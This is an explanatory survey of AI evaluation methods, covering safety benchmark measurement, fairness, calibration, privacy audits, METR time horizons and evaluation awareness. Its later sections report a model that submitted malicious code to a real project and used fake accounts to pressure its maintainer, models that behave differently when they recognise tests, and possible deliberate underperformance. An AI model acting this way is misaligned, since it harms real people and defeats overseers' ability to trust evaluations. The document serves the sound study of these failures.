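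Model size is probably only part of the reason that scores on different tests correlate. Kearns describes an earlier study in which Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models. One general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores, but the number of parameters explained only a quarter of the variation in that factor. Training data and methods presumably matter too.

Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't adjust for general ability when they compared knowledge and reasoning, and they suggest subtracting the first principal component in future work. Until someone does that with their data, it is safer to conclude only that the benchmarks don't separate knowledge from reasoning in this set of models, which includes both very small and very large ones. The two may still be different abilities.

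### Letting the answers sort the questions

In *BenchMIRT* (2026), the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) fitted a multidimensional item response model, without starting from labels, to the answers of 100 open models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Two main dimensions emerged, which Ai2 named general reasoning and safety. BBQ had a correlation of 0.85 with the reasoning dimension and −0.06 with the safety dimension, which agrees with Desai and colleagues' result from a different set of models.

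Because the method works on single questions, it can also show when a benchmark mixes questions that measure different things. In WildJailbreak, the 2,000 harmful prompts line up with safety and the 250 harmless ones with reasoning. HarmBench's copyright questions, such as a request for song lyrics, also show a different pattern from its other questions.

The two dimensions depend on the choice of benchmarks. Ai2 used six reasoning tests and ten from its own safety suite, and acknowledges that a different mix could produce different dimensions. All the models date from March 2025 or earlier. Someone who knows which questions best expose an unsafe model could misuse that knowledge by removing them and publishing an easier test.

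### Weak correlations and properties with several parts

Desai and colleagues argue that weak agreement among safety tests isn't proof that the tests are poor. Their example is the Apgar scale, which doctors use to score newborn babies by adding up five signs, including heart rate, breathing and skin color. The signs needn't correlate for the total to be useful. Two of their privacy benchmarks show how this could apply to AI. One checks whether a model reveals people's email addresses, and the other compares the model's judgments of what information is sensitive with people's. A model could easily do well on one and badly on the other, and a hospital might care about both.

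This defense can excuse any test, because a developer whose bias benchmark agrees with no other can always say that it measures a different part of bias. The claim is more credible if the developer named the parts in advance and said which other tests should agree. Desai and colleagues often assigned labels based on only a phrase or two from a benchmark's paper, so some disagreements may come from their grouping.

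Their results seem fairly stable. Eight of nine main findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released later, and the gap in agreement between capability and safety tests was wider among the newer models. But the study covers only automatically scored, single-turn tests in Latin-alphabet languages, so it provides little evidence about agents or long conversations.

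Collecting the data took about 1,050 hours on high-end chips, but the researchers have published the results. The maker of a new bias benchmark can run it on some of the same models and compare the rankings, which takes much less computing time. If the new benchmark ranks models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do, its maker will still need to read the wrong answers to find out whether the models were biased or confused.

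## Measuring harmful compliance, fairness, truthfulness and privacy

Safety benchmarks that share a label often rank models differently, partly because researchers use the same name for different quantities. For example, attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts that make a model produce a forbidden output under a stated procedure, and it depends heavily on that procedure.

### Harmful compliance

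Most studies start from a list of harmful requests and report the share that succeed, but they allow different numbers of attempts per request. As with pass-at-k, more attempts make at least one success more likely. If each of *K* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If a model has a 5% chance of complying with a harmful request on each independent attempt, the chance that it complies at least once in 50 attempts is 92%. Two teams could therefore report 5% and 92% for the same model and requests, and both be correct.

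*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a published comparison with this problem. Its authors reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack method and 31% for an older one, and concluded that theirs was more effective. But they drew 392 responses per request with their own method and kept the most promising one, while they drew only one with the older method. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the comparison to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another.

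Two models can also have the same compliance rate on one attempt but very different rates over many. Suppose Model A always complies with 20 of 100 harmful requests and never with the other 80, while Model B has a 20% chance of complying with any of the 100 on each attempt. Both score 20% on a single attempt. Over 50 attempts, A stays at 20% and B reaches nearly 100%. A single attempt represents someone who asks once out of curiosity, while 50 attempts represent a determined attacker who can discard the failures. Evaluators could avoid much of the confusion by publishing the rate for several values of *K*, the number of attempts.

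Chouldechova and colleagues treat the success rate as an estimate of the probability of success given a definition of success, a population of harmful requests, and the conditions of the attack, including the number of tries. This probability is the estimand. Two rates are comparable if their estimands are comparable and each rate is a valid measurement of its estimand.

The second condition often fails because of the requests themselves. One large study used 160 "harmful" requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' policies, including one about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten requests under political activities, one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were harmless. The study had reported success rates above 80% in that category as a failure of OpenAI's safeguards. Unequal judge error also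 distorts comparisons. In one of their examples, two systems with a true rate of 50% are measured at 46% and 60%, although the judge is 80% accurate on both.

All of this matters when someone uses the rates to say that one model is safer than another. A tester who only wants to show that a failure is possible can mostly ignore it, since one example is enough.

### Why safeguards weaken across languages

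Earlier studies found that models comply with harmful requests more often in languages with little training text, such as Swahili or Javanese. A higher success rate in Swahili could mean that the model is weaker in Swahili, that Swahili is harder for every model, or that somebody translated the requests badly. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, extend item response theory to separate these. The probability that model *j* responds safely to request *i* in language *L* is

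P(safe) = σ(αᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)])

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The first pair of terms describes the model: θ is its general robustness and δ its extra strength or weakness in that language. The rest describes the request: β is how hard it is to handle safely in English, γ is the added difficulty of the language as a whole, and τ is whatever is peculiar to that request in that language. The weight α plays the same part as discrimination in the two-parameter model.

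A model with a robustness of 2 has an 88% chance of responding safely in English to a request with a hardness of 0 and a weight of 1. If Swahili adds 0.5 to the difficulty of every request, the chance in Swahili is 82%. If Swahili adds another 1 to the difficulty of this particular request, the chance falls to 62%.

Nobody could tell from the data alone whether Swahili is harder in general or many separate requests happen to be harder in Swahili. The researchers therefore chose as anchors 40 requests that behaved similarly across languages, and assumed that most values of τ are close to zero.

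They tested 61 configurations of commercial models from five families on 315 requests in ten languages. Each request was repeated ten times in each language, which gave 1.9 million responses, and an AI judge scored them. The expected pattern held for GPT models, which often failed most in Swahili or Javanese. But 22 configurations failed most often in English, including all 16 Grok configurations and all four DeepSeek ones. Grok's failure rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Misunderstanding doesn't explain this, because only 2.2% of Grok's responses showed that it had failed to understand the request.

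The 22 configurations are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because each configuration is a model at one of four output settings, and all 61 come from about 16 models. On a second dataset, 22 of 53 configurations again failed most in English, this time including eight GPT configurations. The reversal is therefore probably real, but it may not be specific to particular companies' models.

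Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, although it caused some of the extreme cases. One translator had turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car". Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali found notable problems or worse in 11% of the translations they checked. They also looked at 30 well-translated requests with extreme τ and thought that 12 either involved something foreign to the culture, such as a US Social Security number, or sounded less threatening in translation.

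The model predicted failures fairly well in a language it had not seen (AUC 0.875), but for a new family of models, a simple lookup of past failure rates did slightly better than the model (0.863 against 0.834). The list of problem requests also depends on using English as the baseline. When the researchers used other languages as the baseline, two lists of the 100 worst cases shared the equivalent of about 55 entries on average. That is far more than chance would produce, but a developer who wants to repair specific requests should check the list against more than one baseline.

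### Fairness in decisions

For a system that makes yes-or-no decisions about people, the two main families of fairness measures start from different estimands. Demographic parity, the standard behind the income test in DecodingTrust-Fair, compares the groups' rates of favorable decisions:

parity gap = P(approve | group A) − P(approve | group B)

Error-rate measures compare how often the system is wrong about each group. One of them, equal opportunity, looks only at people who deserve approval:

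opportunity gap = P(approve | would repay, group A) − P(approve | would repay, group B)

Suppose a bank gets 100 loan applications from each group, and 60 people in group A and 30 in group B would repay.

| Policy | Group A | Group B | Parity gap | Opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve exactly those who would repay | 60 approved | 30 approved | 30 points | 0 |
| Approve the 45 best applicants in each group | 45 approved, 15 good applicants refused | 45 approved, 15 of whom default | 0 | −25 points |

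When two groups repay loans at different rates, even a perfect predictor fails demographic parity, and a bank that enforces parity has to treat equally reliable applicants differently. Someone who thinks the difference in repayment comes from past discrimination may still prefer to enforce parity.

Parity can mislead because it ignores whether decisions are right. A bank could equalize approval rates by approving the best applicants in one group and random ones in the other. Error-rate measures depend on knowing the right answer, but a bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

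### Fairness in conversation

Researchers usually test chatbots for bias with written questions, such as those in BBQ, because most chatbot replies are not approvals or refusals. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, argue that scores on these tests are too fragile to rely on. They gave 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same questions in 22 formats and ran each format five times. The formats differed only in how the answer options looked and whether the model answered before or after giving its reasons.

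For a typical model and category of question, the format accounted for 55% to 90% of the variance in the score, depending on the metric. Each calculation covers one model and one category, so the only other source of variation was randomness between runs. The format therefore affected the score more than randomness did, but these percentages don't measure how its effect compares with real differences between models.

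The changes in the scores themselves are more worrying. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 is fair, GLM 4.7 Flash's score for questions about sexual orientation ranged from −0.145 to +0.005 across formats, and its score for physical appearance ranged from +0.122 to −0.002. Tang and colleagues describe the second change as a 57-fold difference with a reversal of direction. The ratio is that large because −0.002 is so close to zero, and a score that small is hardly a bias in the other direction. Still, the choice of format could determine whether an evaluator called the model biased or fair. In some categories, models' ranks ranged from first to last as the format changed.

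As an alternative, the researchers had two copies of a model discuss each question. They gave one copy an identity, such as a Black physician, and left the other without one. They then measured how often a copy gave up its answer for its partner's:

shift rate = P(new answer = partner's last answer | the two disagreed)

If a model changes its answer 30% of the time when it plays a White physician and 24% when it plays a Black one, the 6-point difference is evidence of disparate treatment, meaning that its behavior changes with an identity irrelevant to the question. Taking the difference removes the model's general tendency to keep its answer.

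Tang and colleagues collected 8 million conversations from eight open models, using questions from three fairness benchmarks. Some models became more stubborn when playing a person with a stated race, age or gender. Across the eight models and six identities, this effect was significant on all three benchmarks in ten of the 48 combinations, most of which involved "Black" or "Older". GLM 4.7 Flash was the only model that consistently responded differently depending on its partner's race or gender, and it was more receptive to partners identified as Black or female.

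Agreement across three benchmarks is better evidence than a single bias score. But two copies of a model discussing test questions are still quite different from a person asking for career advice, and it isn't clear who is harmed when a simulated physician is stubborn. The researchers also used one format for every conversation. Subtracting one identity's shift rate from another's cancels a format effect that is the same for both, but not one that differs between them. The researchers would need to repeat the conversations in other formats to show that their measure avoids the weakness they found in the tests.

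### Truthfulness: accuracy and abstention

A model can be untruthful by being wrong, by answering when it should admit that it doesn't know, or by sounding more confident than it should. Accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, measures only the first.

Accuracy rewards a model for guessing when it doesn't know the answer. Suppose a model knows the answers to 50 of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses, it gets about 60 right and 40 wrong. If it says "I don't know" instead, it gets 50 right and none wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, even though it got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong and GPT-5-mini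 made far fewer errors.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, then a guess with probability *p* of being right earns p − L(1 − p) on average. Guessing pays only when

p > L / (1 + L)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, any guess is worth making. With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 3, only if it is more than 75% sure.

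Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on four leading models. The model answers each question twice and abstains if its answers are inconsistent. On 4,326 SimpleQA questions, this cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, but the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from 28% to 9%. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. If each wrong answer instead loses a point, the model's average score rises from 0.43 to 0.52.

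They recommend stating the penalty in the question, so that the model knows whether to guess. When the question stated the penalty, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested. Part of this improvement came from a change in method at zero penalty, where the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

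But a high abstention rate doesn't show that a model is following the rule. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. When told to answer only if they were at least 75% sure, they abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it lowered it by 0.8 percentage points. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the stakes rose, so the failure may be partly a weakness of small models. Moon recommends reporting which questions a model declines and whether its decisions respond to the threshold, along with the abstention rate.

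### Truthfulness: calibration

The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin *b* and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 45 right (75%), and gives 40 answers at 60% confidence and gets 24 right (60%). The first bin has a gap of 15 points and the second has none, so the error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0, or 9 points.

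*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) measured a model's calibration on open research problems. The researchers asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unproved conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state its chance on each. After they removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained. The model's average confidence was 61.7%. It settled nine (10.3%) with computer-checked proofs, and its calibration error was 51.3 points.

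The model chose the problems itself, and choosing by high estimates tends to favor overestimates, so it might have looked somewhat less overconfident on someone else's list. Its confidence was still useful for ranking, since it solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more and only 5 of the other 70.

Expected calibration error doesn't measure whether a model's confidence helps in choosing which problems to attempt. A model that had given a confidence of 10% for all 87 problems would have had a calibration error close to zero but been no help in choosing between them. Evaluators should therefore also report a ranking measure such as AUC. The AUC here was 0.714, where 0.5 is chance.

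A model's calibration can also differ between tests. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence on a question-answering test was about 98% and its accuracy about 82%, a much smaller gap than on the conjectures. *MSQA* (2026), which asks about facts specific to particular cultures, found calibration errors from 34.1 points for GPT-5.2 to 68.2 for Qwen3-Next. On the 200 multiple-choice questions of *ConfidenceBench* (2026), larger models were generally better calibrated, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

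### Privacy

A language model can leak private information by repeating a patient's record word for word, or by revealing that the record was in its training data. If a hospital trained a model only on the records of people with HIV, learning that someone's record was in the training data would reveal their diagnosis. In membership inference, an attacker measures how the model responds to a record and uses this to guess whether the model was trained on it. A common measure is loss, which tends to be lower on text the model has seen.

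Contamination can be hard to detect. In experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, a single leaked copy of the test was detectable in the model's loss, but checking only whether the model could write out the solutions would have missed the leak.

Differential privacy turns this kind of leakage into a number. It limits how much any one record can affect the outcome of training: adding or removing the record may change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. An attacker's guess is one such result, so the true positive rate (the share of included records that the attacker flags) can be at most e^ε times the false positive rate (the share of excluded records that the attacker flags). Rearranging gives

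ε ≥ ln(true positive rate / false positive rate)

To use this, an auditor creates test records and tosses a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, the auditor attacks the model and counts the flags. If the attack flags 10% of the included records and 1% of the excluded ones, ε is at least ln(10), or about 2.3. (The common relaxed form of differential privacy allows a small probability of failure, which lowers the bound slightly.)

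The same attack looks harmless if the auditor reports only accuracy. When half the candidate records were in the training data, the attack classifies 54.5% of them correctly, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Yet when it flags a record as training data, it is right 10 times out of 11. That rate depends on the share of candidates that were in the training data. If only one in 1,000 were, about 99% of the flags would be wrong.

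The bound also has sampling error. With 1,000 included and 1,000 excluded records, the auditor would see 100 flags among the included records and 10 among the excluded ones, and could claim with 95% confidence only that ε is at least about 1.5.

Treating a low audit result as proof of privacy is the most serious misreading. The audit gives a lower bound on leakage, and a weak attack gives a bound near zero even when the model leaks private data. Only a mathematical analysis of the training procedure can provide an upper bound.

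Outsiders also have trouble running the test, because they can't randomly choose which records go into the training data. If they instead compare old news articles, which were probably in the training data, with articles published after training ended, an attack could succeed by recognizing the dates rather than detecting memorization. Membership inference also doesn't cover every privacy harm. A model could pass the strictest audit and still repeat something a user just told it in confidence.

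### Adding the measures together

Buyers and regulators would like a single score for trustworthiness, and researchers have been measuring its components for some time. *DecodingTrust*, which Stanford Trustworthy AI Research's *Research Topics* lists as an Outstanding Paper at the 2023 NeurIPS conference, assessed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight properties, including toxicity, fairness and privacy. The Allen Institute's safety suite is a current example. Its BBQ scores rise with reasoning ability, so if the suite's scores were averaged, a model that had only become better at reasoning would appear safer.

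The measures don't share a unit either. An attack success rate of 20%, a calibration error of 9 points and an ε of 2.3 must be converted to a common scale before they can be added, and the score depends on how that scale is set. For the same model, an ε of 2.3 becomes 77 out of 100 if the scale treats an ε of 10 as the worst case, but 54 if the worst case is 5.

Then someone has to choose the weights. Suppose two models have these scores, where higher is better:

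| | Resists harmful requests | Fairness | Truthfulness | Privacy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 85 | 90 | 50 | 80 |
| Model B | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

A hospital that plans to train the model on patient records has good reason to avoid Model A, while a company that will use only public documents may prefer it. Counting privacy twice puts A at 74 and leaves B at 80. A minimum standard for each property would protect the hospital better than any average, because a high score for truthfulness could not make up for a low score for privacy.

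Averages can hide a trade-off even within one property. Gemini 3 Pro's SimpleQA scores, averaged over penalties of 0 and 1, are 0.570 without the answer-twice safeguard and 0.565 with it, although the safeguard cut wrong answers by about two-thirds. The safeguard is worth using if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

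## Whether test results predict behaviour in use

A hospital that chooses a model for its privacy score assumes that the score will hold for its own patients' records and its own staff. External validity is the degree to which a test result holds outside the conditions of the test. At least five of those conditions can differ between the test and actual use.

| What changes | In the test | In use |
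|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Complete, carefully worded questions | Half-remembered symptoms and missing details |
| Users | The evaluator, or a model playing a user | People with different dialects, habits and levels of trust |
| Scaffold | One model with a standard set of tools | A product with other tools, extra safeguards or several agents |
| Time span | One answer or one task | Months of conversation or unattended work |
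| Stakes | Nothing real depends on the answer | A patient or a stranger can come to harm |

### What has to stay constant

Suppose the health service's chatbot handles 95% of complete questions well, but only 70% of questions that leave something out. If 80% of the test questions are complete, it scores 90%. If only 10% of patients' questions are complete, it will handle just 72.5% of them well. In general,

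success in use = Σ w(c) × P(success | c)

where c is a kind of case and w(c) is its share of real use. The service can work out the 72.5% from its existing results, as long as the test included every kind of case that patients bring and the chance of success on each kind stays the same. New weights can't make up for a kind of case that the test left out. They also can't help if patients misread good answers, because the test counted those answers as successes.

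A test can rank models correctly even if it doesn't accurately predict their scores in use. If patients' habits lower every model's score by the same 15 points, the best model in the test is still the best in use.

Evaluators often have another language model play the user, because real people are slow and expensive. Caban describes an experiment that tested this substitution on retail customer-service tasks, with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers underestimated agents' success on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately hard ones, so adding or subtracting a constant wouldn't correct the scores. The simulation was also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English,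 and agents already served the first group less well.

### What a time horizon measures

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, expresses scores in human working time to make them easier to interpret outside the test. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the formula behind METR's original estimates:

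log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, α depends on the model's ability and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the value of t at which p is 50%.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and β is 0.6. Under this formula, the tasks it completes 80% of the time take a person only about 48 minutes. A four-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that someone can rely on the model to finish four-hour jobs. The four hours also refer to a person's working time, since the method doesn't count how long the model takes.

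The human times are estimates. METR typically has about four software engineers attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the 228 tasks that Nguyen and Fithian analyzed, METR had too few valid times and used an expert's value instead. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a task's difficulty for AI does not rise evenly with human time. It hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold.

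Claims about the pace of progress are safer than claims about a particular time horizon. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the error multiplies every horizon by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR recruited stronger engineers for the harder tasks, which the reanalysis could not test.

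### Why long tasks are harder to measure

In METR's latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimate the doubling time at about 3.6 months and find that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The older set of tasks had become too easy. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the set contains few very long tasks and that the human completion times for these are more often guesses. The January version had 31 tasks of eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). With so few long tasks, the analyst's choices affect the estimate more. In a research note, METR (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons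 by up to 20% and had less effect on older models.

Longer tasks are expensive to calibrate. Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks, at 32 hours per attempt, would require 3,200 hours of specialist work, or nearly a million dollars at $300 an hour. Models also usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization, which makes those people less useful as a baseline.

Much research work has no automatic scorer. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so these results show a gap in current performance, but not that progress has stopped.

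### From test tasks to real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how agents perform on the company's own research, so it provides a comparison from real work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

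Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data discredit forecasts based on time horizons. At an 80% success rate, Naam puts the benchmark horizon at 33 times the one OpenAI observed internally and 41 times Google's. The benchmark horizon is converted from Epoch Capabilities Index scores, so these ratios also depend on the conversion.

The gap looks smaller at a 50% success rate. If agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, OpenAI's 50% horizon is probably around two to four hours. METR's 27 hours is roughly 7 to 14 times as long, though the two figures may not describe the same models.

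The two sets of figures also estimate different quantities. METR's tasks come with full instructions and a program that checks the result, while real work includes vague requests and perhaps, as Naam acknowledges, some that nobody could complete. The selection of real work can also favour agents, because staff may give them the jobs they expect them to finish. OpenAI's figures are the better starting point for forecasting how much of its research can be handed to agents, and METR's are better for comparing two new models, because both models face the same tasks.

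### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Written biology tests suggest that models know more than many experts. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a 2025 set of questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialties.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory to measure how AI help affected their performance. Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant.

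A written test gives the model a clear question, but a novice in the lab first has to notice that something has gone wrong and describe it, then carry out the advice by hand. The trial included those steps, so unlike an accuracy score such as DualChem's, it estimated uplift directly.

The trial was too small to rule out a benefit from AI. With about 77 people per group and few successes, it had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if AI more than tripled the completion rate, to about 22%. When the researchers pooled the separate tasks, they estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The trial also used models from mid-2025, and today's models are considerably more capable.

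### One agent or a team

Companies increasingly run several agents together, but many safety tests examine one at a time. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) found that teams can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams did less checking, and they more often ignored problems or passed them on.

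This can outweigh the benefit of having more agents, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a single agent has an 80% chance of checking for a dangerous error. If three agents each kept that 80% chance and acted independently, at least one would check 99% of the time. But if each agent's chance drops to 30% because it relies on the others, at least one checks only 66% of the time, which is less often than the single agent.

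In the experiments, naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. Group chats and mutual critique did not reliably help. A safety result therefore applies to the particular arrangement of agents tested, and a company that changes who is responsible for what needs to test again.

### When a model recognizes the test

A model shows evaluation awareness when it appears to recognize that it is being tested. Testers usually look for signs of this in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, and count the runs that mention a test. This count misses any recognition that the model doesn't write down. Developers can also examine the model's internal patterns. In tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5's 2025 system card, the developer's report on testing, Anthropic suppressed patterns linked to recognizing tests, and some kinds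 of misbehavior became more common.

Awareness matters because it can separate conduct in tests from conduct in use. If a model recognizes a share r of its tests, its rate of good conduct in them is

good conduct in tests = r × g₁ + (1 − r) × g₀

where g₁ is how often it behaves well when it recognizes a test and g₀ is how often it does so otherwise. Suppose g₁ is 100%. A model that recognizes 60% of its tests and scores 98% must behave well in 95% of the tests it doesn't recognize. If its successor recognizes 80% and also scores 98%, that figure is only 90%. The scores are equal, but in real use the successor could misbehave twice as often.

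This makes some recent results hard to interpret. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends. The system card also reported more signs of evaluation awareness, according to extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). Awareness doesn't weaken the inference if g₁ and g₀ are equal, but evaluators need evidence that they are.

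### The UK replay

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The Institute had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

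*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Institute replayed this attack. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another program inventing the responses to its actions, or asked it direct questions. None of the model's actions reached the real internet.

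After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Its attack rate didn't change. It attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section saying "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. (Wilson's 95% interval for that rate is about 4% to 30%.)

A written test of Mythos 5's judgment would therefore have been reassuring but wouldn't have predicted what the model did. Six of the seven models in this experiment showed a similar gap between answers and actions. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

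One objection is that the added information was false, because the replay was a simulation. A model that saw through it and attacked would have harmed nobody. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it often showed awareness of the simulation. But the maintainer in July was real, and Mythos 5's reasons for believing otherwise were often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although human developers also keep such files.

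Claude Opus 5.5, the seventh model, produced no attacks for the researchers to analyze. They think this may be partly because it more often reasoned that someone might be testing its alignment, which generally led models not to attack. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement in newer models. Either could reduce attacks, so the attack rate alone can't show which explanation is right.

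Awareness of being tested can also make a model's behaviour look worse. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may attack because it believes nobody can get hurt, whereas one that thinks it is being checked may hold back. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. That seems right, because some models also produce such reasoning in real use, where acting on it could do harm.

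### When a low score means little

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. A success proves that the model can do the task at least sometimes, but a failure may only mean that the tester used a poor prompt, too few attempts or a weak scaffold.

Suppose a model completes 15% of a set of dangerous tasks with a basic scaffold and 35% with a better one, and its developer has promised extra safeguards above 25%. If the developer tested the model only with the basic scaffold, it would wrongly conclude that the safeguards weren't required. Someone may also build a better scaffold after release, so a finding that a model lacks an ability can become outdated even if the model doesn't change.

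A model might also underperform on purpose, for example if it has learned that a high score leads to restrictions. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it had an AI review the model's reasoning for signs of this. OpenAI also answered a checklist about whether the results could be misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, and adds that the review caught many cases of cheating. This assurance depends on the model's reasoning being informative and the developer's answers being accurate. METR expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

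Good elicitation can make a test less like ordinary use. The Institute turned off safeguards to see the full range of what models would do, which is appropriate for testing a claim about dangerous ability. To test a claim about what customers will experience, the evaluator should leave the product's safeguards on.

### Evidence from the field

Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, distinguish a system's immediate outputs from its second-order effects, such as changes in how people work. They recommend finding problems through red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, and using field tests to learn how often those problems occur in regular use. A randomized field study also includes a comparison group, so it can show what the system changed. The main drawback of these methods is the people and time they require. Hong and colleagues needed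 153 volunteers and a laboratory, and they published their results on mid-2025 models in February 2026.

Monitoring after release covers far more people and can keep up with new models. Weidinger and colleagues describe how it could also improve the tests. If monitoring showed that people often misunderstood and misapplied working AI-written code, evaluators could start testing whether code is easy to read as well as whether it runs. Something similar has happened in medicine, where health officials issued guidance on representation in trials after a US database of medical-device failures revealed problems linked to race.

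Monitoring has no comparison group, however, and users decide which tasks appear in the data. Monitoring can also require reading private conversations. Developers hold most of the records, so outsiders see only what they choose or are required to release.

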